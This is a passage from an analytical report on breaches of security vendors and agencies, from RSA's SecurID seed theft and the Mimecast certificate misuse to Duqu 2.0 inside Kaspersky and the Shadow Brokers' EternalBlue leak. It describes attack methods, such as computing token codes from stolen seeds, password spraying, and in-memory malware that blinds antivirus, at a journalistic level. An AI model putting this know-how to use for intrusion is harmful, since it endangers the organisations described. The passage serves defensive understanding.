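The better argument for serious harm is that the SVR might have wanted the tools because they were not its own. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes a remark from the *New York Times* that attackers in risky situations prefer not to expose their best tools and can use somebody else's. If they are caught, they lose nothing valuable, and the evidence may point to the wrong culprit. The SVR does use other people's tools. In a May 2021 advisory, American and British agencies reported that its hackers had been controlling victims' machines with a free,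 open-source framework, according to The Washington Times (2021). The NSA said in its notice of the advisory that the hackers were still exploiting publicly known flaws.

This habit also makes FireEye's copies less attractive to a careful spy. Anyone can download a free framework, so using one doesn't point to a particular attacker, while hundreds of published rules could connect FireEye's tools to the theft. The 40 per cent of the kit that FireEye had written itself was harder to replace, but Picus found that those tools also relied on known techniques.

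The thieves may have learned more from reading the tools than they could have gained by running them, because the changes FireEye's testers had made to the public programs show which methods still got past security products in 2020. The published rules could not undo anything the thieves learned this way. Neither FireEye nor the Treasury discussed this possibility.

### Whether anyone used the tools

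On 8 December FireEye said that it had not seen anyone use or distribute the stolen tools. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, said in *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* that it had received no reports of malicious use either, though attackers could use the tools to take control of systems. Mandia repeated in his statement to the House on 26 February 2021 that FireEye had seen no evidence of use. That April the Treasury warned of what would happen "if" somebody used or published the tools, but did not allege that anyone had. There appear to be no public reports of either since.

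How much this silence reveals depends on what the thieves might have done. If they had published the tools, thousands of people would have downloaded them and the security industry would have known within hours. The industry would have noticed a little more slowly if criminals had widely used unaltered copies, because most large security products soon had FireEye's rules. Defenders could also check old records against the rules, as Palo Alto Networks did, which might have revealed use before December. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that nobody released the tools or used them on a large scale.

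The lack of reported use is only weak evidence that the SVR did not quietly use the tools itself. The agencies said in the May 2021 advisory that the SVR's hackers appeared to have changed their methods to avoid detection after the July 2020 report on them. They would surely have altered FireEye's tools too. An altered tool, used by a few careful operators against a few chosen targets, might never trigger a detection rule. An investigator who found one could still have trouble identifying it as FireEye's. A modified Rubeus, for example, might have come from FireEye's kit or from any of the many other people who have modified Rubeus, and outsiders could not compare it with FireEye's version, which the company has kept private.

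FireEye was in the best position to recognise its own tools. It had the originals, its software ran on many customers' networks, and it was investigating dozens of the SVR's other victims in the months after the theft. Finding its tools there would have embarrassed the company, but it had publicly promised to look for them, and other companies investigating the same intrusions could have contradicted a false denial. Its February 2021 report is good evidence about those first months but little evidence about later years, when fewer people were looking and the thieves had had time to rewrite any tools they wanted to keep.

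Stolen tools can also be sold without becoming public. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026) concerned Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg. According to The Dallas Express, the broker had acquired at least eight tools stolen from an American company, which made them solely for the US government and certain allies, and sold them to at least one unauthorised buyer. FireEye's kit would have been harder to sell, because much of it was available free and buyers would have known that defenders had detection rules for the rest.

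## Secrets stolen from RSA and Mimecast and used against their customers

Unlike FireEye, the security firms RSA (in 2011) and Mimecast (in 2021) had to tell their customers that thieves had used something stolen from the firm in an attack on one or more of them. The thieves had taken secrets that customers' login systems trusted, rather than red-team tools, and these secrets helped them get past protections the customers had bought from the firms.

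### How a SecurID token works

RSA, a security company in Bedford, Massachusetts, made SecurID, a key fob that displays a six-digit number that changes every minute. Employees type the current number along with their user name and password when they log in. Finextra reported in 2011 that an estimated 40 million employees of large organisations used the fobs.

When RSA made a token, it stored a long random number in it, called the seed. It also gave the customer a file of the seeds in its tokens, and the customer loaded the file onto its login server. Each token has a clock as well. Every minute it puts the seed and the time through a fixed formula, F, and shows six digits of the result:

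```
code at 09:41 = six digits of F(seed, 09:41)
```

The server does the same calculation with its own copy of the seed and checks that the numbers match. The token never has to contact the server, because both already have the seed and the time.

The formula is the same in every token, and outsiders had worked out the original version by 2000, so the protection depends on keeping the seed secret. A guessed code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and the server normally locks the account after a few wrong guesses, but someone with the seed can calculate the right code on any computer. The token stays on its owner's key ring, so the owner has no reason to report it missing.

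The thief still needs the employee's user name and password, or the PIN that many companies use instead, and needs to know which seed is the employee's. Malware that records what the employee types can supply all of this. Dark Reading reported that RSA had shipped about 25 million devices, which is lower than Finextra's estimate of users, perhaps because some people ran SecurID as a program. A thief with the seeds for all 25 million could calculate what each device was showing when the malware recorded a code. With a million possible codes, about 25 devices would match. A second recorded code would almost certainly leave only one, and the employee's account would then be no better protected than it would be by a password alone.

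### From a recruitment spreadsheet to the seeds

In 2021 two former RSA executives, Sam Curry and David Castignola, described the break-in on a podcast made with Cybereason, the security company where Curry then worked. In the second part, *RSA Breach*, Curry said the attackers began with an RSA recruitment partner with much weaker security. The partner and RSA regularly emailed each other spreadsheets, and the attackers sent one with malware hidden in it. When an employee opened the file, the malware ran without any warning. According to RSA's own account from April 2011, the spreadsheet contained a zero-day exploit for Adobe Flash, a program that played animations. The malware was a version of Poison Ivy, a remote-control program that Curry considered old even then.

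The attackers worked their way from that computer into accounts with more access. According to the first part of the podcast, Malicious Life's *Season 3 / Episode 116*, an employee noticed suspicious data leaving the network on Monday 14 March 2011 and shut down production to stop it. About half of the data had already gone. Staff traced the data and found an encrypted file of secret material for SecurID. A tool that checked outgoing data should have blocked encrypted files, but it was corrupted and let this one through.

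RSA did not say publicly at the time what the file held. Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* reporter who interviewed former employees after their ten-year confidentiality agreements had expired, reported in 2021 that the file held the seeds. RSA's later offer to replace its customers' tokens supports his account, since a new token has a new seed.

RSA's analysts watched the intruders for a while before trying to remove them. Curry said about eight people were at the keyboard, keeping regular hours and taking lunch breaks. Their day, he said, was almost exactly 12 hours apart from RSA's, which pointed to China. The analysts then found a second, more skilled group from the same country that had hacked the first. Working hours are weak evidence, because several countries share China's time zone and attackers can choose when to work. General Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, gave the accusation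 more weight in March 2012, when he told a Senate committee that China was behind the theft.

### What RSA told its customers

One RSA manager argued that the company did not need to say anything because no law or contract required it. Art Coviello, who ran RSA, angrily rejected this. RSA published an open letter at 16:01 on 17 March, by Curry's count 21 hours after the company became sure of the theft.

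Coviello's letter said the attackers had taken information about SecurID, but it left out what customers most needed to know. He wrote that he was confident the information did not "enable a successful direct attack" on any customer (Redmond Magazine, *RSA SecurID Security Tokens Compromised by Hackers*, 2011), but that somebody might use it to weaken the login check as part of a broader attack. Mohan (2011), in *RSA Breach Notification*, told readers of the SANS Internet Storm Center that nothing was known beyond the letter. Curry and Castignola each spoke to hundreds of customers over the following weeks, and the podcast mentions confidentiality agreements, so some customers probably learned more in private.

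Coviello's assurance was accurate in the same narrow sense as FireEye's in 2020. An attacker with only the seeds would fail, because logging in also required a password. But the attackers had just fooled RSA's staff with an email, and could presumably get passwords from a customer's staff the same way. A customer that knew its seeds had been stolen could have stopped relying on its tokens that week.

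Coviello later said RSA had held back the details to avoid showing the hackers how to mount further attacks. This is a poor reason, because people who had gone to such trouble to steal the seeds must have known what they were for. Other criminals might have learned something from a fuller letter, but they didn't have the seeds.

### The attack on Lockheed Martin

Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor, detected intruders on its network on 21 May 2011, about nine weeks after RSA's letter. It said that it had noticed them almost immediately and had lost no customer, programme or employee data. In early June RSA confirmed that the attackers had used information taken from it in March as "an element of an attempted broader attack" on Lockheed, Finextra reported. Lockheed told the *New York Times* that its own investigation had also found that the theft from RSA contributed to the attack.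 Finextra mentioned rumours of similar attacks on other weapons manufacturers and reported that Northrop Grumman had suspended all remote access to its network, but RSA confirmed only the attack on Lockheed.

Curry has since said the stolen file was probably useless. It was encrypted, and in March RSA did not know whether the thieves also had the key. In April, about five weeks after the first attack, attackers tried again and failed because RSA had still not reconnected its systems. RSA's staff first assumed they wanted the other half of the file. In October 2011, according to Curry, the staff found evidence that the attackers had probably come for the key, which meant they could not have had it before. RSA's managers decided not to announce this because they thought customers had already dealt with the risk and more news would only do more harm.

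Curry's account and RSA's June statement cannot both be right unless the attackers found the key somewhere else, because they could not have used a file they were unable to read against Lockheed. Curry was in a good position to know, but he did not describe the October evidence, and he was defending the record of a company he had helped to run. RSA's June statement went against its commercial interest, and Lockheed, which had its own records, agreed with it. The presence of two groups inside RSA also weakens Curry's inference, because the group that came back for the key in April may not have been the one that attacked Lockheed in May. The June version is more likely, although neither company published its forensic evidence.

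In his June letter, Coviello offered to replace tokens for customers that used them mainly to protect corporate networks and intellectual property. Banks with many ordinary account holders could instead have RSA monitor their transactions for fraud. EMC, which owned RSA, put the cost of the breach at $66 million for that quarter. Replacing the tokens was slow as well as expensive, because a hardware token's seed cannot be changed remotely. RSA had to make and ship new tokens, and each customer had to hand them out.

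### Mimecast's certificate

An organisation that keeps its email in Microsoft 365 has its own separate area of Microsoft's cloud, called a tenant. Mimecast sold products that worked inside its customers' tenants, including one that backed up mailboxes and one that checked messages between colleagues. These products had to connect at any hour, with nobody there to type a password or a code from a phone, so they used a certificate, a digital identity document with a matching secret key. Once a customer had told Microsoft to accept the certificate, anybody with the key could connect to the customer's tenant as Mimecast.

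The SolarWinds intruders got hold of a certificate issued by Mimecast. Mimecast (2021) said in its final report that they had entered through the SUNBURST backdoor, as they did at FireEye, and moved to a few Windows servers in part of its production systems. They accessed certificates there, along with information about connections to customers' servers.

About 10 per cent of Mimecast's customers used the connection that this certificate protected, according to the company's first notice, as reported in Security Magazine's *Mimecast certificate compromised by a threat actor*. Mimecast had well over 35,000 customers, so the key probably gave access to several thousand organisations. The intruders used it against what Mimecast called a "low single-digit number" of them, or roughly one in a thousand.

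Mimecast did not name these customers or say what the intruders read. It reported no evidence that they had seen email or archives "held by us on behalf of our customers". That statement covers mail on Mimecast's own servers but not the targeted customers' mailboxes at Microsoft, which the connection was meant to reach.

Microsoft discovered the misuse and told Mimecast in January 2021. The intruders were using the certificate from internet addresses that did not belong to Mimecast. If the connection had accepted the certificate only from Mimecast's addresses, they would have had to work from inside Mimecast's network, where its staff might have noticed them.

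Mimecast made a new certificate and asked customers by email, by phone and through notices in its products to switch to it. Microsoft disabled the stolen certificate on 18 January, six days after Mimecast's public announcement, when most customers had switched. The stolen certificate worked until then, but disabling it immediately would have cut off the backup and checking services of every customer that had not yet switched. Microsoft watched for further misuse in the meantime.

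The intruders may also have copied encrypted passwords that customers in the United States and Britain had stored with Mimecast so that it could connect to their mail servers and staff directories. Mimecast knew of no case of the passwords being decrypted, but it advised all those customers to change them. RSA had faced the same uncertainty about an encrypted file ten years earlier. Mimecast could act as if the passwords had been decrypted because a customer can change a password in minutes. It also found that the intruders had downloaded part of its source code, which it thought was too incomplete to build any of its services.

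A thief with a stolen RSA seed still needs a password, whereas Mimecast's certificate was enough on its own to open a mailbox. That made the certificate more dangerous than a seed, but it was much easier to cancel.

### Malwarebytes and CrowdStrike

On 15 December 2020, two days after FireEye published its analysis of SUNBURST, Microsoft warned two more security firms, Malwarebytes and CrowdStrike, about suspicious activity in their Microsoft accounts. Microsoft had probably begun searching its records for signs of the intruders' methods.

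The anti-malware company Malwarebytes did not use SolarWinds products. Malwarebytes (2021) said the intruders got in through an unused email-protection program that was still connected to its Office 365 tenant. They added their own certificate to the program's account, so they did not need to steal one from the program's maker. They could then log in as the program and request messages from Microsoft's servers. They must already have had administrator rights in the tenant to add the certificate, but Malwarebytes did not say how they got those rights.

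The intruders at Malwarebytes reached "a limited subset of internal company emails". The company also checked its source code and its build and delivery process, reverse-engineered its finished programs, and found no changes. The check mattered because an altered update could have let the intruders into customers' systems, as an altered Orion update had at FireEye.

CrowdStrike bought its Microsoft Office licences through a reseller, which managed them from its own account. CrowdStrike (2020) reported that this account had made abnormal requests to Microsoft's cloud over 17 hours several months earlier, and had been used in an attempt to read email. The attempt failed because CrowdStrike did not keep its email in Office 365. The company said it could not attribute the attempt and knew of no connection to SUNBURST. Malwarebytes and CRN's *CrowdStrike Fends Off Attack Attempted By SolarWinds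 Hackers* treated it as the work of the SolarWinds group. They are probably right, since the method fits. The Hacker News (2020) relayed a *Washington Post* report that Russian government hackers had used a Microsoft reseller to steal email from at least one private company.

CrowdStrike's staff found it surprisingly hard to work out what the reseller's account was allowed to do. Microsoft had not documented many of the steps, and some of the information was visible only to users with the highest level of administrator rights. CrowdStrike released a free tool that lists such permissions, but it could not retrieve those of resellers, which each company had to look up by hand.

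None of the three firms first learned of the activity from its own staff. Microsoft could see logins across many customers, so it could notice one certificate or one reseller's account being used oddly. A single firm would have seen only its usual email-protection program or its usual reseller. A cloud provider's warning is therefore worth taking seriously, but customers can't rely on getting one, and Microsoft told CrowdStrike about the reseller's account months after it had been active.

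### Many customers within reach, few attacked

The breaches of RSA and Mimecast were supply-chain attacks, carried out mainly to reach other organisations. In each, far more customers were exposed than are known to have been attacked. Coviello wrote in his June letter that the thieves most likely wanted information they could use to target defence secrets, and the only target RSA confirmed was a defence contractor. The SolarWinds intruders were as selective with Mimecast's customers as they had been with the recipients of the Orion update.

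A spy who can use a stolen secret against thousands of customers will use it against very few, so the average customer is safer than the headlines suggest. That doesn't help a customer that a foreign government particularly wants to spy on, which would be among the first the thieves tried. Such a customer might have excellent security of its own, but the supplier's secret would bypass it. The customer also could not have seen the theft, which took place on the supplier's network.

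Customers can limit what a supplier's secret opens by taking ordinary precautions, as two cases from December 2020 show. Removing an unused program would have closed the intruders' route to Malwarebytes' email. CrowdStrike lost nothing because its reseller's account gave no access to mailboxes. The question of what a stolen secret would open also applies to any other supplier that holds working keys, including the makers of scanners that run inside their customers' build systems.

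### Stolen identities in 2026

In November 2026 Google described a Russian group that used what it had learned inside one American organisation to break into another. Google calls the group COLD RELIC, and others call it Star Blizzard. According to Help Net Security's *Russian spies turn one cloud breach into a stepping stone* (2026), the US Justice Department places it in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, so it is separate from the SVR's hackers. Google did not name either organisation, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that either was a security firm. The group usually targets government officials, defence contractors and non-governmental organisations.

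The first intrusion was in late 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Espionage Actor Star Blizzard Focuses on Cloud Identities* (2026). The hackers had the password of an administrator with full control of the organisation's cloud accounts, and sent login requests to the administrator's phone until one was approved. They then downloaded the entire shared drive and the lists of employees, and deleted security alerts about their activity. They also registered their own login devices and passkeys (login keys stored on a device). FireEye caught the SVR registering a device in 2020, but this group stayed for several months.

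In 2026 somebody posing as an employee of that organisation messaged a person at the second one on an encrypted app. During the conversation the impostor sent links that led to a false login page and then to a document on the subject they had been discussing, so that nothing seemed wrong. The target logged in, and the hackers used the stolen login to register a device of their own and download files. Google connected the two cases through the web address of one such link, which contained a reference to the first victim.

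The stolen files showed the hackers who worked at the first organisation, whom those people dealt with and what they were likely to discuss. This was all they needed to impersonate staff, without having to log in to the organisation's systems as an employee. Google also saw the group send phishing emails in the names of the organisation's staff after it had removed the intruders. The stolen information could not be revoked, unlike Mimecast's certificate, which the company could cancel within days.

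## Kaspersky, Microsoft and SentinelOne as sources on what defenders know

Some attackers break into a security company to find out what it knows about them. The spies who broke into the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab in 2014 probably had this aim, and the SVR looked for material about itself when it read Microsoft employees' email in 2023. Hackers linked to China probed the American security company SentinelOne in 2024, but their purpose is much less clear.

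### What a defender's files are worth to a spy

An attacker who knows which traces a security company watches for, such as a file name or a server's address, can change those and keep everything else. Otherwise, the attacker has to guess or change everything, which takes a lot of work.

A company's open investigations can be even more useful to a spy. Suppose a spy has malware in 50 organisations and a security company finds it in three of them. The company will often study it for weeks or months before publishing, because publication warns the attacker. A spy who reads the draft report learns which three infections the company found and how it detected them. The spy can then remove the malware from the other 47 organisations and return later by a different route. If the company's files don't mention the operation, the spy can carry on with more confidence.

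FireEye's catalogue of past intrusions would have been useful for both purposes. A company that loses such material may not know which files the thief read.

### Duqu 2.0 inside Kaspersky

By 2015 Kaspersky Lab, which is based in Moscow, had exposed several governments' spying tools, many of them apparently American, British or Israeli. Early that spring, one of its engineers noticed odd network traffic while using a company server to test a prototype product for detecting advanced attacks. *Kaspersky Finds New Nation-State Attack* (Zetter, 2015) reports that the company eventually found a couple of dozen infected systems. Kaspersky named the malware Duqu 2.0 because it shared much of its code with Duqu, a spying program researchers had discovered in 2011.

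Kaspersky Lab's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015) traces the intrusion to an employee's computer in one of the company's smaller Asia-Pacific offices. The computer had all the latest fixes, so Kaspersky believed that the intruders had used a zero-day, probably delivered by a deceptive email. Kaspersky could not confirm this because the intruders had wiped the mailbox and the browsing history.

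They then appear to have used another zero-day, CVE-2014-6324, which let an ordinary user become an administrator of the whole network. Kaspersky inferred this from log entries and recovered no copy of the exploit. As administrators, the intruders could spread the malware in Windows Installer packages, which companies use to install ordinary software. They changed the encryption and file names from one attack to the next, so an antivirus company that found one victim would have trouble using what it had learned to find the others.

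Most malware saves a copy of itself on the disk so that it can start again after a reboot, and security products look for those copies. Duqu 2.0 ran almost entirely in memory, which a computer clears when it restarts. The intruders infected servers that seldom restart and used them to reinfect any machine that did. In case a power cut cleared the memory of every machine at once, they also left a small driver on a few machines with a direct internet connection. They could log back in through those machines with stolen passwords and install everything again.

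Kaspersky's own antivirus software should still have noticed programs behaving oddly in memory. The intruders got around it with a zero-day (CVE-2015-2360) in the Windows kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. From the kernel they altered the antivirus program's driver so that it treated the malware as part of the antivirus program and stopped checking it. The malware could also gain the protection that the antivirus software gives its own processes, which prevents an administrator from shutting them down. On machines with security software from any of 11 other makers, it could start a genuine program from that maker and replace its code in memory, so that the list of running programs showed a familiar name.

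Most infected machines received only a small backdoor. On machines that interested them, the intruders installed an 18-megabyte package with dozens of plug-ins for collecting passwords, screenshots and documents. They hid the stolen data in image files and sent it out through the few machines with the driver, which made it look like encrypted web traffic. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, told WIRED that the intruders probably rated their chances of detection as "close to zero".

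The prototype that detected the attackers was for one of the products they had come to study. They had either not obtained it or not adapted their malware to it in time.

The intruders soon knew that Kaspersky had found them. They wiped the first victim's mailbox four hours before Kaspersky's investigators identified that computer. Raiu suspected that the intruders had noticed when the company disconnected many of its critical systems from the internet. According to a Kaspersky Lab statement, founder Eugene Kaspersky thought it highly likely that they also removed their malware from other victims' networks after the discovery, which would have destroyed much of the evidence of what had happened to those victims.

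### What the evidence says about the motive

Kaspersky announced the breach on 10 June 2015, a day after Microsoft fixed the kernel flaw. The company said in *Duqu is back* (2015) that it strongly believed the intruders mainly wanted information about its newest technologies. These included its product for detecting advanced attacks, a secure operating system, and the Kaspersky Security Network, which collects reports of new threats from customers' computers. The intruders also showed great interest in its current investigations and none in its sales, marketing, communications or legal departments. According to WIRED, they were especially interested in Kaspersky's work on the Equation Group and Regin. The Equation Group is the company's name for hackers widely believed to be the NSA's, and Regin is a spying tool believed to come from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

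Dark Reading's *Duqu 2.0 Attack On Kaspersky Lab Opens Chilling New Chapter* reported that Eugene Kaspersky was "pretty sure" the intruders were studying how his company finds and processes malware, and which samples its staff examine by hand. Antivirus companies receive far more files than people could read and let software judge most of them, so a spy who knew what gets a file sent to an analyst could try to write malware that avoids that review.

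The technical paper listed the same interests but said the exact reason for the attack was "still not clear". Kaspersky did not publish the intruders' searches or a list of the files they took, and Raiu said the image files made it hard to estimate how much had left the network. The company had logs showing how the malware moved from computer to computer, and knew which machines had received the large package. It presumably worked out the intruders' interests partly from whose machines those were.

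This is reasonable evidence that the intruders were interested in researchers and developers, but weaker evidence of what they meant to do with the information, because someone planning to hide a backdoor in Kaspersky's products would have targeted the same people. Kaspersky checked its source code and found no changes, although the intruders had had months to make some. Its explanation is therefore probably right, though it was also flattering to a company that sells detection.

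Vikram Thakur of Symantec, a competitor that had studied Duqu 2.0, called the attack on Kaspersky unprecedented. He knew of many attacks on security companies, but no other in which a government seemed to be after their research. The attackers who breached RSA in 2011, by contrast, wanted a way into its customers' networks.

### The reports of Israeli spies

Kaspersky declined to name the country responsible. Duqu 2.0 had also infected venues for the international talks on Iran's nuclear programme, from which Israel was excluded. In the 2011 attacks, the group worked less on Fridays and apparently not at all on Saturdays, which fits an Israeli working week. The intruders also planted false clues in the code, including the nickname of a Chinese hacker, so such small details deserve some suspicion.

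In October 2017 the *New York Times* reported that the intruders were Israeli. According to the Anchorage Daily News reprint of the article, *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), they had watched Russian government hackers using Kaspersky's antivirus software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Antivirus software would suit such a search because it can read every file on a computer and sends reports back to its maker. The Israelis gave the NSA screenshots and other documentation. Their information was much of the basis for a September 2017 order telling American federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products.

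The Washington Post's *Israel hacked Kaspersky, then tipped off the NSA about what it found* reported that the Israelis had seen the NSA's hacking tools on Kaspersky's network. An NSA investigation then concluded that the Russian government had the tools.

Kaspersky Lab (2017) replied that it had not been involved, knew nothing of the matter and could not investigate claims without evidence. It said it was confident it had removed every Duqu 2.0 infection. Later that month Eugene Kaspersky acknowledged that his analysts had come across an NSA tool in 2014 and said he had ordered them to delete it at once, according to DW's *Kaspersky denies aiding Russia*. The company said no third party had received it. These statements are hard to reconcile with the *Post*'s report that the Israelis saw the tools in 2015, unless one of the dates is wrong.

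Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and neither government has published the screenshots. The claim that Israel was behind the break-in is more believable than the claim about Russian searches, because it fits the choice of other victims. The second claim rests on the officials' word alone, and the *Times* said it was unclear whether Kaspersky's staff had knowingly helped. If the reports are right, the Israelis learned about another country's spying as well as Kaspersky's methods, though nothing in the reports shows that they had expected to find the spying.

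### The SVR's breach of Microsoft

Microsoft's Brad Smith told the senators that the SVR wanted to learn what technology companies knew about its hackers. Less than three years later, the SVR was searching Microsoft's email for that information.

According to Microsoft's first account (2024), the hackers began in late November 2023 with a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts so that no single account gets enough wrong guesses to lock. One password opened an old account in a tenant that Microsoft had used for testing. The account had no second login check, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024), so the password was enough.

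The forgotten test account had permissions it should not have had, which then let the hackers into "a very small percentage" of Microsoft's corporate mailboxes. These belonged to senior managers and to employees in cybersecurity, legal and other departments, and the hackers copied some emails and attached documents. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024, after about seven weeks, and disclosed the breach a week later.

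Microsoft said the hackers had at first searched its email for information about themselves. This is the clearest evidence of motive in the three cases because it is based on what the intruders looked for. Microsoft did not publish the emails or the searches, but it had little reason to invent this.

Microsoft also did not say what the hackers found. A security employee's mailbox might hold internet addresses that Microsoft had linked to the group, or the names of customers it was about to warn. The hackers could have used this information to decide which servers to abandon. No public evidence shows that the SVR changed its methods because of what it read, but outsiders would have trouble identifying such a change because the group usually changes its methods after exposure.

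The stolen mail also contained passwords, keys or similar secrets, some of which customers and Microsoft had sent each other by email. On 8 March 2024 Microsoft reported that the hackers had been using information from the emails to get, or try to get, into other systems, and had reached some of its source code and internal systems. It had found no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers. The hackers had also increased their password spraying about tenfold between January and February, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*.

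Microsoft told investors in its 19 January filing that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. It filed a week after the discovery, when nobody could yet have known what the hackers would do with the mail.

On 2 April 2024 CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies, and made it public on 11 April. If the SVR had stolen an agency's emails with Microsoft, the agency had to work out what they contained, replace any passwords or keys in them, and secure its most powerful Microsoft accounts. The directive could limit the damage from the stolen passwords, but no similar order could deal with whatever the SVR had learned about Microsoft's investigations.

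### The probing of SentinelOne

SentinelOne sells software that detects attacks on its customers' computers. *Follow the Smoke*, which it published in June 2025, describes a reconnaissance operation against the company in October 2024 by a group its researchers called PurpleHaze. Reconnaissance generally means examining a target's systems from outside to see what might be open to attack.

Early in 2025 the researchers also helped disrupt an intrusion at the company that managed hardware for SentinelOne's employees. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Espionage Crews Circle SentinelOne in Year-Long Reconnaissance Campaign* described the company as a contractor that handled employees' laptops. The researchers linked the intrusion to a wider campaign using ShadowPad, a backdoor that several Chinese groups share. The dates are less certain than the June report suggests, because in April the same researchers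 had dated an intrusion at a former hardware supplier to 2024 and attributed it to PurpleHaze, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Espionage Campaign* (2025).

Someone who controls a laptop supplier could tamper with a machine before an employee receives it, or find out who uses which model. SentinelOne examined its infrastructure, software and hardware and concluded that the attackers had not got in. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because its staff had been watching the group for months and knew what to look for.

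Paganini's *SentinelOne warns threat actors targeting its systems and high value clients* summarises an April report in which SentinelOne's researchers also suggested why attackers target security vendors. They named insider access, misuse of legitimate channels and supply-chain attacks. Criminals also want security products to gain high-level access, switch off defences or test malware before using it. The ransomware gang Black Basta tried out several security platforms before its attacks.

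Black Basta's method costs much less than Duqu 2.0 did, because it needs only a working copy of the product. Eugene Kaspersky made a similar point in 2015, remarking that the intruders had spied on technologies that were partly available under licence. But a copy of the product shows only what the software detects, so a spy who wants to know which attacks the company's analysts are investigating, or what they plan to detect next, still has a reason to break in.

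Nothing shows that the hackers who probed SentinelOne wanted this kind of knowledge. They apparently took nothing from the company, so it published no files or searches that could reveal their aim. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the wider activity hit more than 70 organisations in manufacturing, government, finance, telecommunications and research. SentinelOne was confident that the attackers were linked to China, but that link doesn't establish what they wanted. They may have been after its detection methods, or its customers, some of whom they had also probed. They may also have been examining many companies' servers, including SentinelOne's. The hardware company may have had other clients who interested them more.

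## How the NSA and CIA lost their own hacking tools

The spies who broke into Kaspersky were especially interested in its files on the Equation Group, the hackers widely believed to work for the NSA. By then the NSA had probably lost many of that group's tools, although the public did not find out until 2016.

The NSA and the CIA both lost large collections of hacking tools between about 2013 and 2016, despite security measures that might seem to make them safer keepers than a private company. They vet their staff, keep secrets on separate networks and employ their own counterintelligence officers. In both cases, the public learned of the loss from whoever had ended up with the tools.

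### The Shadow Brokers

On 13 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some hacking tools, said they came from the Equation Group, and invited bids for the rest. The tools exploited flaws in firewalls and other network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Cisco had not known about at least one of the flaws, and the companies had to release fixes.

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. American investigators presumed a link to the Russian government, partly because the group revealed the tools instead of immediately selling them, according to Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016). This is weak evidence, since the group had also tried to hold an auction.

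The investigators' main theory was that an NSA employee or contractor had left the tools on a remote computer during an operation around 2013, and that Russian hackers had found them. That person admitted the mistake soon afterwards. The NSA did not tell the equipment makers and could keep using the tools. It adjusted its sensors to detect anyone else using them, which might also reveal what rival spies were after. Reuters reported that the agency did not feel obliged to warn the makers because the sensors detected no use against American or allied targets.

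Investigators also suspected Harold Martin, a contractor the FBI arrested in 2016. He had taken home an enormous quantity of classified material, allegedly including almost all of the NSA's library of hacking tools. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to retaining defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison. There is no public evidence that the Shadow Brokers got anything from him, and they continued to post messages while he was in custody.

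In October 2016 the group published a list of servers that the Equation Group had supposedly hacked. On 8 January 2017 it posted a listing of its files. Itkin and Cohen (2021) noted in *The Story of Jian*, an analysis for the Israeli security company Check Point, that this listing clearly showed the group had the NSA's Windows exploits. The group released them on 14 April.

That month the group also correctly identified Jake Williams on Twitter as a former member of the NSA's hacking unit. Williams, a security expert who had written about the Shadow Brokers on his company's blog, had never disclosed this publicly, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a reprint from the *New York Times*. The group probably could not have learned this from the tools alone, so it may have had other records or a source inside the agency.

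### EternalBlue from the patch to WannaCry

EternalBlue, one of the exploits released in April, used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable computer could take it over without a password or any mistake by the user.

The NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, former employees told the *Washington Post* in a story the *Daily Herald* reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal". The early version often crashed the computers it attacked, so the NSA's hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw EternalBlue exploited was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret.

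Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, told the *Post* that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, the agency's former director, said that it reported about 90 per cent of the flaws it discovered to the software's makers. That figure offers limited reassurance, because the agency had most reason to keep the flaws most useful for spying, which tend to be in widely used products.

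After learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. Microsoft normally credits whoever reports a flaw, but it credited nobody for this one, according to Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017). On the day of the Shadow Brokers' release in April, Microsoft told reporters that nobody except reporters had contacted it "in relation to the materials released by Shadow Brokers", according to Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017). Microsoft's statement could still be true if the NSA had described the flaw before the release without mentioning the group.

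Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) covered 12 of the leaked exploits. Updates had already dealt with nine, four of them only a month earlier, and the other three did not work on versions Microsoft still supported. The next day, the American government warned in CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) that the tools could pose a critical threat, particularly to unsupported software. But Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the *Post* that no senior official had publicly stressed how urgent the March update was. Within two weeks of the release, researchers had counted more than 200,000 computers infected with the leaked tools.

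On 12 May, 59 days after the fix and 28 days after the leak, criminals released WannaCry, according to the *Post*. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to spread to other computers by itself. It infected hundreds of thousands of machines. A researcher stopped it within about 12 hours by registering a web address that each copy looked up before it ran, which worked as an off switch.

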